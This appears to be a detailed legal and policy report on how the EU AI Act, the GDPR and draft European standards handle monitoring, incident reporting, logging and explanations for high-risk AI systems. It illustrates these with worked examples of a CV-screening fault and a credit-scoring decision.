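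A recruiter opens a rejected application, and the output explanation lists eleven months without work and no recent training. Both are true, so the rejection looks reasonable. Reading more files doesn't help much. The system turned down 160 carers a week before the redesign and now turns down 176. If the new form has caused some carers to be rejected but none to be recommended, the fault accounts for 16 of those 176 rejections. A recruiter checking these rejections at random would find an affected one about once in eleven files, and would then have to recognise it.

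A weekly count shows the fault clearly. At a rate of 20 per cent, the employer should expect 40 recommendations among 200 carers. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.7. This week there are 24, which is 16 fewer than expected, or about 2.8 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce such a low count in only about two weeks in a thousand.

The count doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps the carers who applied that week wanted jobs they were less qualified for. To find out, the employer could compare explanations from before and after the redesign, and would see that career gaps now carry more weight. So the explanations are useful once the employer knows from the count where to look.

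Someone also has to think of counting carers. Privacy law makes data on traits such as ethnicity or health hard to use. The new Article 4a(2) allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. It expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

Automatic checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the employer sets an alarm for any week in which the count is at least two standard deviations below 40, meaning 28 recommendations or fewer. If the fault is present, the alarm has about a five in six chance of going off in the first week. If nothing is wrong, it would still go off roughly once a year. That is tolerable for one alarm, but the employer has no reason to monitor only carers. Twenty such alarms, covering different groups, sites and types of job, would produce roughly 20 to 25 false alerts a year.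 The real number would probably be higher, because a new job advertisement can change who applies and make the counts vary more than this calculation assumes.

Someone has to investigate each of these alerts, and a recruiter who found no fault behind the last ten may well dismiss the eleventh. If the employer moved the threshold to three standard deviations (23 recommendations), the twenty alarms together would give about one false alert a year. But the alarm for carers would then miss the fault in its first week slightly more than half the time. Klein and his co-authors described this difficulty with rigid thresholds, and the Act gives no guidance on where to set them.

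A small employer would find the drop harder to notice. With 20 carers a week, it expects four recommendations, so getting two or three looks like an ordinary week. It would need about ten weeks of figures to get as clear a signal as the large employer gets in one week.

### Records and timely information

The large employer's log contained the evidence from the first week. But a log can satisfy Articles 12 and 26(6) even if nobody reads it for six months. It helps someone who already suspects a fault and decides to check the log, but an overseer who suspects nothing needs to receive information without asking for it, while there is still time to act.

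In the example, 16 carers miss a recommendation each week that the fault goes undetected. An employer that counts recommendations before sending its rejections can hold the first week's batch and perhaps harm nobody. An employer that reviews its logs every quarter discovers the fault after 13 weeks, when about 208 carers have missed a recommendation and other people have taken many of the jobs.

The employer also needs the log to date the change, connect it with the new form and find the applicants it should reconsider. But a complete log doesn't prove that the employer monitored the system. Article 12 treats logs as a way to enable monitoring under Article 26(5), which would make little sense if keeping them already counted as monitoring.

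Automated alerts also save the employer little time if they go to the wrong person. An analyst may receive an alert but have no power to hold the rejections, while the recruiter who has that power doesn't hear about it until the end of the month.

### What the provider must follow after release

The provider usually sees less of each deployment than the deployer does, but it can see many deployments. Under Article 72(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 14, so the provider should also check whether people can still oversee the system effectively. For example, it should identify a problem if an update makes a screening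 system more accurate but hides its warnings in a submenu.

For small employers, the provider's monitoring may be the only kind that can find a fault quickly. Ten employers with 20 carers each produce as many figures in one week as one of them would in ten weeks. Pooling the figures works if the same fault affects all ten employers, as it would if the provider had supplied the new form.

But the provider may not get the figures. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and deployers must inform providers only "where relevant". A provider that hosts the software can collect much of the data itself, within the limits of privacy law. If an employer runs the system on its own servers and sends nothing back, the provider may have little to analyse except complaints. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page describes post-market monitoring as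 a way for providers to take corrective action "in a timely manner". Article 72 sets no interval for collecting or analysing data, and requires only that the monitoring system be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The July 2026 amendments left these duties unchanged but weakened the document meant to specify them. The older text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page required the Commission to adopt a template for the post-market monitoring plan by 2 February 2026, through a binding act that also listed the plan's required contents. The amended Article 72(3) instead calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, the template is voluntary and providers will have more flexibility to tailor monitoring to their organisation. They must still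 have a plan and include it in their technical documentation, but the EU has given up the binding list, which was the obvious place to set metrics or intervals for every provider.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published its own guide to the plan. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the guide calls for continuous tracking of indicators, automatic alerts when they shift, regular tests of performance and accuracy, and basic training for supervisors. Under this approach, software can monitor the system continuously while people respond to alerts and study the results of the regular tests.

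### When a fault becomes a serious incident

Article 73 sets the firmest deadlines in the chain, and they apply to serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

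According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It must do so no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

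The maximum reporting periods all start when somebody becomes aware of the incident. If an employer notices a serious incident eight months after it began and the provider reports it ten days later, the report can still be on time. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement of draft guidance on Article 73 lists early detection of risks among the article's aims. The deadlines can speed up reporting, but detection depends on how well the deployer and provider monitor the system.

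It is uncertain whether the CV fault must be reported. EU equality law doesn't protect carers as such, but women do most unpaid care, so the employer may have discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as incidents or malfunctions, and accepts indirect causation. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* takes the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. But for fundamental rights, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a high threshold, requiring interference that is significant and on a large scale. Sixteen lost recommendations a week at one employer might not reach it. If the provider had supplied the same form to fifty employers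 of that size, the total would be 800 a week, and probably only the provider could calculate it.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for concentrating on single systems and single occurrences. Its main concern is systems that interact, such as the pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. Article 72 partly covers this by requiring providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The criticism about single occurrences also applies to the CV fault, even though it involves only one system, because no individual rejection looks like an incident and the harm becomes apparent only when someone examines the rejections together.

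The deployer may have to take over the provider's role. Article 26(5) applies the reporting rules to a deployer that can't reach the provider, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that, under the draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. An employer in that position would have to report and investigate a fault in a system it didn't build, using whatever logs and instructions the provider had left.

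## Do the rules require an explanation of individual outputs?

None of the monitoring duties covers explanations of single outputs, so any duty to give overseers such explanations has to come from the word "interpret" in Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c). The word leaves open whether a loan officer who knows what a score of 0.31 means must also know what produced it. In 2023 the legislators had before them a text that would have partly settled this question.

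### What Parliament proposed and what survived

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. ("Users" were the organisations that the final Act calls deployers.) In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints beside the Commission's text. Parliament wanted Article 13(1) to require three things:

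- providers and users can "reasonably understand the system's functioning";
- the provider uses "all technical means available", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art when the system reaches the market, to make the output interpretable;
- the user knows in general how the system works and what data it processes, and can therefore explain its decisions to the people affected.

The final Article 13(1) contains none of this. It returns almost word for word to the Commission's sentence.

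A regulator could therefore hardly argue that the word "interpret" implies a duty to use every established technique, since Parliament proposed that duty and the negotiators left it out. If SHAP were acknowledged as part of the state of the art in 2027, Parliament's text would probably have obliged the supplier of the bank's scoring system to include it or something equivalent. Under the final text, the supplier can look for a simpler way to make the score usable.

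This doesn't show that the negotiators decided against explaining outputs, because Parliament's clause was never clearly a proposal for output explanations. It asked that users know "generally" how a system works, which is different from knowing the reasons for one result. Its opening sentence also replaced interpreting the output with understanding the system's functioning. The final text restored the Commission's wording and so made the output the focus of the article again. Parliament also lowered some demands. The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while Parliament asked only for sufficient understanding of the relevant ones. Gyevnar and colleagues had called full understanding an impossible task for black-box models, which are too complex for people to follow from input to output.

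Much of Parliament's idea survived elsewhere. Parliament wanted the instructions for use to describe how far a system can explain its decisions, and the final Article 13 has a similar item, though only "where applicable". Parliament's proposed general principles, in Article 4a, defined transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability". The negotiators dropped that article, but Recital 27 of the final Act repeats the definition. The right to an explanation that Parliament wanted for affected people became Article 86. The negotiators may have thought Article 86 dealt with explanation, or they may have disliked an open-ended technical duty, but the texts alone don't show which.

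Courts would probably give this drafting history limited weight. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) looks at a provision's wording, context and purpose, as it repeated in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring. Drafting history can support an argument based on these, but it is rarely enough on its own.

### How much "interpret" demands

While the Act was still a proposal, people debated what it would mean for opaque AI systems. Some argued that companies would have to replace black-box models with transparent ones, and others that explainable AI (XAI) techniques, such as SHAP and LIME, might help companies comply. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti and colleagues (2023) concluded that the Act neither requires XAI nor bans black-box systems. In their reading, it pursues its aims through transparency, including documentation, and through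 human oversight. They also noted that XAI has technical limitations and remains an active area of research.

That conclusion is about techniques, and it probably holds for the final Act, since Article 13(1) is so close to the Commission's proposal. But a provider can be free to choose its technique and still have to achieve a particular result. If the bank's officers can't interpret a score correctly without reasons, the supplier has to make reasons available, for example with SHAP or by building a points table that needs no extra tool.

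The answer may differ between systems. Panigutti and colleagues illustrate their analysis with software that monitors students during exams. Suppose the software flags a student for looking away from the screen. An invigilator can play back the video and judge whether the student was cheating. The invigilator has to know what the software flagged and when, but hardly needs to know how the model weighed the angle of the student's head. A credit score comes with no such recording. The officer can reread the applicant's file, but can't see how the model turned it into a score of 0.31.

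Gyevnar and colleagues, who worked mainly from the Commission's 2021 text, give a more general reason to expect this kind of variation. They argue that XAI research tends to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a means of promoting other values. They suggest asking which design decisions help or hinder the transparency the law is meant to achieve, and think it is a mistake to read the Act's transparency requirements as engineering instructions. If they are right, a duty to explain outputs should arise only where overseers need explanations to do their job.

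In the same analysis, Gyevnar and colleagues find a basis for a stricter reading in the text of Article 14(4)(c). They take "interpretation tools and methods" to refer to XAI, and conclude that the article seems to require explanations after the system produces an output.

Combined with the rest of Article 14, this makes a strong case. Overseers must interpret the output "correctly", which suggests more than reading a probability, since that requires no special tools. Under point (d), they must also be able to disregard or override the output. Suppose an officer knows from payslips that an applicant has a job, but the screen shows only a score of 0.27. The officer can't tell whether the system took the job into account, so they can only override the score on a hunch or reassess the whole application. If the screen also showed that "no current employment" had added 0.09 to the score, the officer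 could quickly spot the mistake. Without such an explanation, the ability to override a score is hard to describe as effective oversight.

A provider could cite several details of the text against a duty to explain individual outputs. In the 2021 proposal, overseers had to take the interpretation tools into account "in particular", but the final text has "for example", which makes the tools an illustration. Article 13 requires information about explaining outputs only "where applicable". The provider also writes the instructions for use before anyone applies, so they can't contain the reasons for an applicant's score. As Gyevnar and colleagues note, the Act's examples of outputs are content, predictions, recommendations and decisions, not internal values such as a model's weights. The officer has to interpret the score, which isn't obviously the same as understanding the calculation behind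 it.

Article 14 is probably best read as requiring reasons for an output when an overseer has no other practical way to judge whether the output is right. In other cases, the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" allows a provider to leave them out. The supplier of the credit score would therefore have to provide reasons, but the supplier of the exam software might not. No court has tested this interpretation. *Unlocking the Black Box*, an analysis of the Act, calls explainability one of the Act's fundamental principles but adds that the exact techniques and requirements are still to be determined.

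A provider that adds an explanation tool should expect to be held responsible for it. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that authorities should assess such a tool as part of the system it explains, even if another company made it, because it has to be calibrated to that system. They consider an incorrect explanation arguably more damaging than none. They also warn that providers may keep outdated explanation tools, because if replacing one counts as a substantial modification, the provider must have the whole system reassessed even though its scores haven't changed.

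### A separate right for the person affected

Article 86 of the AI Act creates an express right to an explanation, and it belongs to the person affected by a decision. That person can use it under these conditions:

- a deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a safety system for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
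- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider. According to Cutter's *Explain yourself*, an overview of the law on explainability, the duty to explain falls on the deployer because only the deployer has the context to understand what part the system played.

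The right doesn't cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and EU or national law can restrict it. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Like post-market monitoring, it probably has no effect before December 2027, and the exemption for older systems could make some people wait longer.

Parliament had wanted broader wording. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of its position, mentions decisions that significantly affect people's "socio-economic well-being" as well as their fundamental rights. The final article omits that phrase, so a refused borrower would have to present the complaint as one about, for example, discrimination. The test is whether the affected person considers the decision harmful, which helps the borrower.

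Article 86 concerns the bank's decision, and the score may be only part of it. If an officer weighed the score against the applicant's payslips and savings, the bank has to say so. If the decision rested on the score alone, the bank probably can't explain the main elements of the decision without explaining which factors determined the score.

The bank may not be able to explain its decision, and this is where the loss of Parliament's wording has its clearest effect. Parliament's Article 13 would have linked the provider's transparency to the user's ability to explain decisions to affected people. The final Article 13(1) links it to the obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter, which include the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not Article 86. The bank therefore owes the applicant an explanation, but no provision clearly obliges the provider to make one possible. A bank buying a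 scoring system would be wise to include that obligation in the contract.

Providers can also argue that overseers have no implied right to reasons, because legislators wrote an explicit right to an explanation in Article 86 and could have done the same for overseers. This argument has some force against a general duty to explain outputs, but less against a duty to explain them when overseers need it. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do without specifying the means, so the fact that it doesn't mention explanations doesn't show that overseers can always do without them.

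Some people have a right to reasons for a decision, no matter who or what makes it. A public authority that refuses a benefit, for example, often has to justify the refusal. Gyevnar and colleagues draw on earlier work by Jongepier and Keymolen to argue that an automated process "inherits" such a duty from the official it replaces.

### What counts as a sufficient explanation

The GDPR has given people affected by automated decisions a related right since 2018. Article 22 protects them from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds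 a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article contains the words "right to an explanation". Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation, and scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR required one. Two judgments have largely settled the question.

The first involved SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that the scoring is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If only the lender had made a decision, Article 22 might not have applied to SCHUFA. Similar reasoning may well apply inside a bank. If the loan officers sign off on whatever the score suggests, the bank will struggle to argue that a person made the decision.

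The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information it disclosed suggested that she was creditworthy. An Austrian court found that the company had breached the GDPR, and another court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

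The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data and let the person understand which of their data the system used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The duty to explain the system applies even when it is complex.

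The Court also suggested that, for credit scoring, the national court could find it enough for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, like the one about debt in the earlier loan example.

The words "actually applied" could be a problem for some of the other methods. The bank never used LIME's simplified formula to make its decisions, and a language model's written reasons may reflect the actual calculation even less. A counterfactual is easier to defend because a company can check it by running the changed data through the real model. However, the Court did not rule on any of these techniques, and an approximation that closely matches the model might still describe its principles well enough.

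The company can't use trade secrecy to withhold everything. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, explains that the company can be required to give protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With those scores, CK could have checked whether the company treated her consistently with other people. That would have been a small step towards showing how the system behaves over time. The CJEU's account of a sufficient explanation covers the mechanism and CK's own result, but not a comparison with other people's scores.

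### Have the proposed GDPR amendments changed these rights?

As of December 2026, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 remain in force unchanged. The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in another part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the digital rights network EDRi said this would weaken a key safeguard. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a first compromise draft in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

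The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists no change to Article 22 but describes one that could affect requests under Article 15. A company could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This is unlikely to affect an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan. The text may still change in negotiations. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that these would begin only after members of the European Parliament had agreed their own position.

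### Can one explanation serve the applicant and the overseer?

The rights in the GDPR and Article 86 help a person contest a decision after it has been made. Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise harm while the system is in use.

| | GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act Article 86 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The controller, which decides why and how to process the data | The deployer | The provider, through the system's design |
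| Who receives the information | The person affected | The person affected | The overseer |
| Which decisions or uses | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Significant decisions based on a listed system's output, even if a person decides | Any use of a high-risk system |
| When | Usually after the decision, on request | After the decision | During use |
| What for | Contesting the decision | Understanding the decision and exercising other rights | Preventing or minimising harm |

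After the two judgments, Article 86 will probably matter most where a person makes the decision with the system's help. If the system decides alone, the GDPR will usually already require an explanation, in which case Article 86 does not apply.

A single calculation could technically serve everyone in the table. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, by Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), scores ten explanation methods against different provisions of the Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it leaves out facts that influenced the output and whether it stays stable when the input barely changes. They grouped these properties under faithfulness, robustness and complexity, weighted each one by how strongly they thought a provision demands it, and averaged the groups.

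SHAP scored highest for both purposes. Under Article 86 it scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. Under Articles 13 and 14, for which Sovrano and colleagues found no limit on complexity, it scored 0.88 and 0.8, an average of 0.84. Their ratings and formula give LIME only 0.40 and 0.30. DiCE, which produces counterfactuals, gets about 0.67 and 0.61. It loses most of its points on stability because it can suggest different changes each time it runs. Two applicants with the same file could therefore receive different advice, which is a weakness in the kind of explanation that the CJEU thought might be enough.

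These figures are tentative, despite their decimal places. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and although Sovrano and colleagues revised every one, the ratings are still judgments about how the methods compare with one another. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the ranking, but that test didn't vary the ratings. The exercise also assumes that Articles 13 and 14 require explanations with certain properties, so it can't show whether they require explanations at all. The authors present the scores as a guide for choosing methods, not as proof of compliance.

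In their analysis, an Article 86 explanation has to be short and concern one case, and it needn't cover the model's full rationale. For Articles 13 and 14, they think the explanation should be reasonably complete and cover the system's general behaviour as well as single outputs. A bank could calculate SHAP values once, then give the applicant the two or three main factors in a letter and show the officer the full set on screen.

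Even then, the applicant and the officer need different information. The applicant can use the counterfactual about debt to decide what to change before applying again, but the officer learns almost nothing from it about whether the score is right. The officer would learn more from a warning that the system's data includes few applicants like this one, or that a field in the file is empty. A bank that expects a complaint will also want a letter that makes the refusal look well founded, whereas an overseer needs to see the reasons for doubting it. Copying the letter onto the officer's screen could therefore make the officer more likely to accept a bad refusal.

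The applicant can sometimes catch an error that the officer can't. If the bank's system misreads a short job as no job, the explanation "no current employment" looks plausible to an officer who sees only the system's data, but the applicant who receives it knows at once that it is false. Applicants can't catch every kind of fault, though. The carers in the recruitment example would have been told, correctly, that they had been out of work for eleven months, and would have had no way of knowing that the system used to treat such gaps differently.

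Relying on applicants also has drawbacks. The applicant has already been refused, has to ask for the reasons, and then needs someone at the bank to take the reply seriously. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Edwards and Veale's warning about the "illusion of a legal right", where companies may get away with poor automated decisions by attaching some kind of explanation, even one that nobody can use to challenge the result. A bank that corrects each contested refusal separately may also never notice that the refusals have the same cause. It could find the fault if someone counted the letters and saw that thirty applicants in one month had written back to say that they do have jobs.

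## How do the draft European standards turn the duties into requirements?

The AI Act doesn't specify whether a loan officer must see reasons, trends or both, so for most systems the practical answer will come from the harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If a cited standard required only a monthly review of refusals to oversee a credit-scoring system, an authority that wanted weekly alerts would have to show that the system fell short of Article 14 even though its provider had followed the standard.

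The standards won't cover every duty. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its request to the standards bodies covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. Those articles include logging, transparency and oversight, but not the deployer's duty to monitor (Article 26) or the right to an explanation (Article 86). A harmonised standard is therefore unlikely to set how often an employer checks its figures, except indirectly, through what providers have to put in their instructions.

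### Where the drafts stand

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. They first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for the committee, still listed that document as prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). By March there was a separate Part 3 on transparency and oversight, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the committee later split that part too. Older articles about 18229-1 may therefore mean the combined document, and 18229-2 used to be the number of a draft on accuracy and robustness.

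| Document | Subject | Stage as of December 2026 | Text available openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry began on 28 May 2026 | Contents, introduction, scope, first definitions |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft | Scope |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry began in mid-2026 | Contents and scope |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international) | Final draft | Long sample of the late 2025 draft |
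| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight (international) | Ballot on the draft ended in February 2026 | Scope |

None of these standards is final, so none gives a presumption of conformity yet. In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. The German comment period for Part 3 ended on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN sells that draft from €105.20 and Part 1 from €90.50. A free table of contents lists a draft's topics but not its requirements, so conclusions about Part 3 are inferred from its headings.

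The related standard EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers need, was the first standard for the AI Act to be published, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. According to ETUC, its draft had failed its first vote in the enquiry, which drew 1,288 comments. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records.

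EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At that pace, Part 3 would be cited in the summer of 2027, roughly four months before the first high-risk duties apply. Many providers will have to design their interfaces before then, using the Act's wording and national guidance such as Spain's.

### Three categories of oversight measure

Part 3's contents list, which DIN publishes, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The list doesn't define these terms, but judging by their names, all three could apply to the earlier example of the employer whose system began rejecting too many carers after the application form changed.

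| Category in the draft | What it could mean for the employer | Could it stop this Friday's rejections? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A manager examines the past quarter's rejections | No, although it could prevent later ones |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Software counts the carers recommended and alerts a recruiter if there are too few | Yes, if the alert goes off and the recruiter can hold the batch |
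| Continuous monitoring | A recruiter follows the recommendation rates while the system works | Yes, if the recruiter notices the fall |

Continuous monitoring is one of three categories, and an earlier clause covers the "selection and documentation of measures". The likeliest reading is that a provider identifies the risks and then chooses measures to suit them, so not every system needs someone watching it all the time. This would be consistent with the Act, which probably doesn't require live monitoring either. But the headings would also fit a rule that some systems need all three.

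A provider that offered only retrospective review would often struggle to meet Article 14, which requires overseers to be able to intervene in a system's operation or stop it. Review might come early enough for software that marks exams if the school releases the grades two weeks later, but it would come too late for a system that sends out rejections itself. Retrospective review could also mean rereading individual decisions, which would involve explanations as much as trends.

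The clause on a "reaction timeframe" could matter more than the three categories. It presumably concerns how long a person has to respond before a problem causes harm. The employer has until Friday, whereas software that disconnects part of an electricity grid may act within a fraction of a second. If the draft makes providers estimate this time and choose measures that fit within it, it would provide a way to work out how often someone has to check the system, which the Act lacks. A quarterly review would then be too infrequent for the employer, whatever "monitor" means.

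Another heading, "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", may be meant for cases like the grid software. A person can't overrule a system that finishes before they see anything. They can only set its limits beforehand, as with the car's emergency brake, and review what it did. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) includes constraints that the system can't override among the provider's tasks. How strictly the draft defines infeasibility will matter, because a provider may be tempted to call human intervention infeasible when it is merely expensive.

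A further clause deals with "overload and conflict". The employer with twenty alarms faces mild overload, and a hospital ward can face much worse. The draft might limit the number of alerts, rank them, or only require providers to consider the problem. Any of these would go beyond the Act, which has no rule on how many warnings one person can be expected to handle.

All of this starts with "identification of risk scenarios", the first step in the clause on risk management. If a provider doesn't foresee that an employer might remove the box for career breaks, it has no scenario for that fault and may not design an alert for it. General checks, such as comparing each group's recommendation rate with its past rate, depend less on the provider's foresight.

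### A separate clause on interpreting outputs

Output interpretation has its own clause, separate from the three categories. It covers "output interpretation support for designated persons" and training material for the same people. This structure suggests that a provider can't satisfy the draft with only a dashboard of trends or only explanations of single outputs. The clause takes up about one page, compared with about four for the three categories, but a short clause can still contain a demanding requirement.

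None of the headings contains the word "explanation". "Interpretation support" could mean SHAP values beside a score, or only a note on what the score represents. The headings therefore don't settle whether "interpret" in Article 14 includes understanding the reasons for an output. Part 2, on transparency, may address this, but the scope given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists only "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance". The phrase "designated persons" at least identifies the audience as overseers.

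The heading "Testing for automation bias" is more surprising, because Laux and Ruschemeier had expected the cost to deter standards bodies from prescribing empirical tests. The draft has a separate heading for awareness of the bias, so it seems to call for more than a warning in the manual. A provider might, for example, hide known errors among a hundred recommendations and count how many of the errors test users accept.

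The draft probably doesn't prescribe such an experiment in detail, because both headings and the start of the next clause fall on the same page. The result may also depend on whom the provider tests, since users who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than a recruiter with sixty files to finish by Friday.

Other headings in the draft concern how oversight is divided between provider and deployer. One clause covers the conditions for leaving oversight measures to the deployer, including "limitations on residual risk". This could stop a provider from leaving all oversight to the bank. The same clause covers "deployer-implemented notifications", perhaps alerts that the bank sets up from the provider's specifications.

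For remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match, the draft lists "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The first apparently means that the software would block an unconfirmed match, and the second might keep each reviewer from seeing the other's verdict.

### Which events the logs must capture

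More of Part 1 is public. The sample in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes the introduction, scope and references as well as the table of contents. The headings on events to log follow the purposes in Article 12, and one covers events for "supporting deployer in monitoring system operation".

The draft seems mostly to give providers a method for choosing which events to log. According to its introduction, it contains "requirements for how to determine exactly which events are logged". VDE reported in December 2025 that the draft distinguished changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. The employer's new application form would be an outside change that altered the data, so a log designed this way might have recorded the fault both as an outside change and as a change in the data.

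The clause on deployer monitoring takes up less than a page, compared with about three for the rules on remote biometric identification. The clause's heading suggests that it covers events that support monitoring, and Part 1 is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market. The clause can therefore require a provider to record the figures an employer needs, but it probably can't require the employer to read them.

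Part 1 also lists the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of that standard's content counts as requirements of Part 1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one fits it to the Act and adds the annex that links its clauses to legal requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 may also support Article 12 directly, at least in part, if the Commission's assessment is positive, as ETUC expects.

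iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* contains a long sample of the late 2025 draft, though the final draft may differ. The draft defines monitoring, which the Act doesn't, as the "ongoing observation and assessment" of a system's behaviour, outputs and context, by automated tools or human operators, to detect relevant events. This definition covers the employer's automatic count of carers but probably not a yearly audit.

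The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a sample of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also treats monitoring as repeated checks on a system. It adds the words "repeatedly" and "using inputs including measurements" to a general definition of monitoring as determining the status of a system. Neither definition mentions explaining an output.

The ISO/IEC 24970 draft also requires the technical documentation, where applicable, to "recommend a frequency and scope of monitoring for relevant events". A provider of CV-screening software could therefore have to recommend a specific interval, such as once a week. However, under the Act, technical documentation is for authorities and assessment bodies. The employer gets the instructions for use, so the recommendation helps the employer only if the provider repeats it there. Part 1 has a clause on instructions for use that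 might require this.

The draft's introduction says timing depends on the use case. Some situations need logs in real time or nearly so, and others allow delayed analysis. It also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Part 1 has a matching clause on "continual reassessment of events to log". This clause would help in the carers' case if the provider learned of the redesigned form and asked what else the log should record.

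The draft lists three kinds of trigger for a log entry: events in operation, such as an unusual input; results of automated monitoring, such as signs of unwanted bias or model drift (a gradual change in how well a model fits its data); and human oversight, such as a manual intervention. If a provider applied all three, an employer could see both that the recommendation rate for carers had fallen and that no recruiter had overruled the system.

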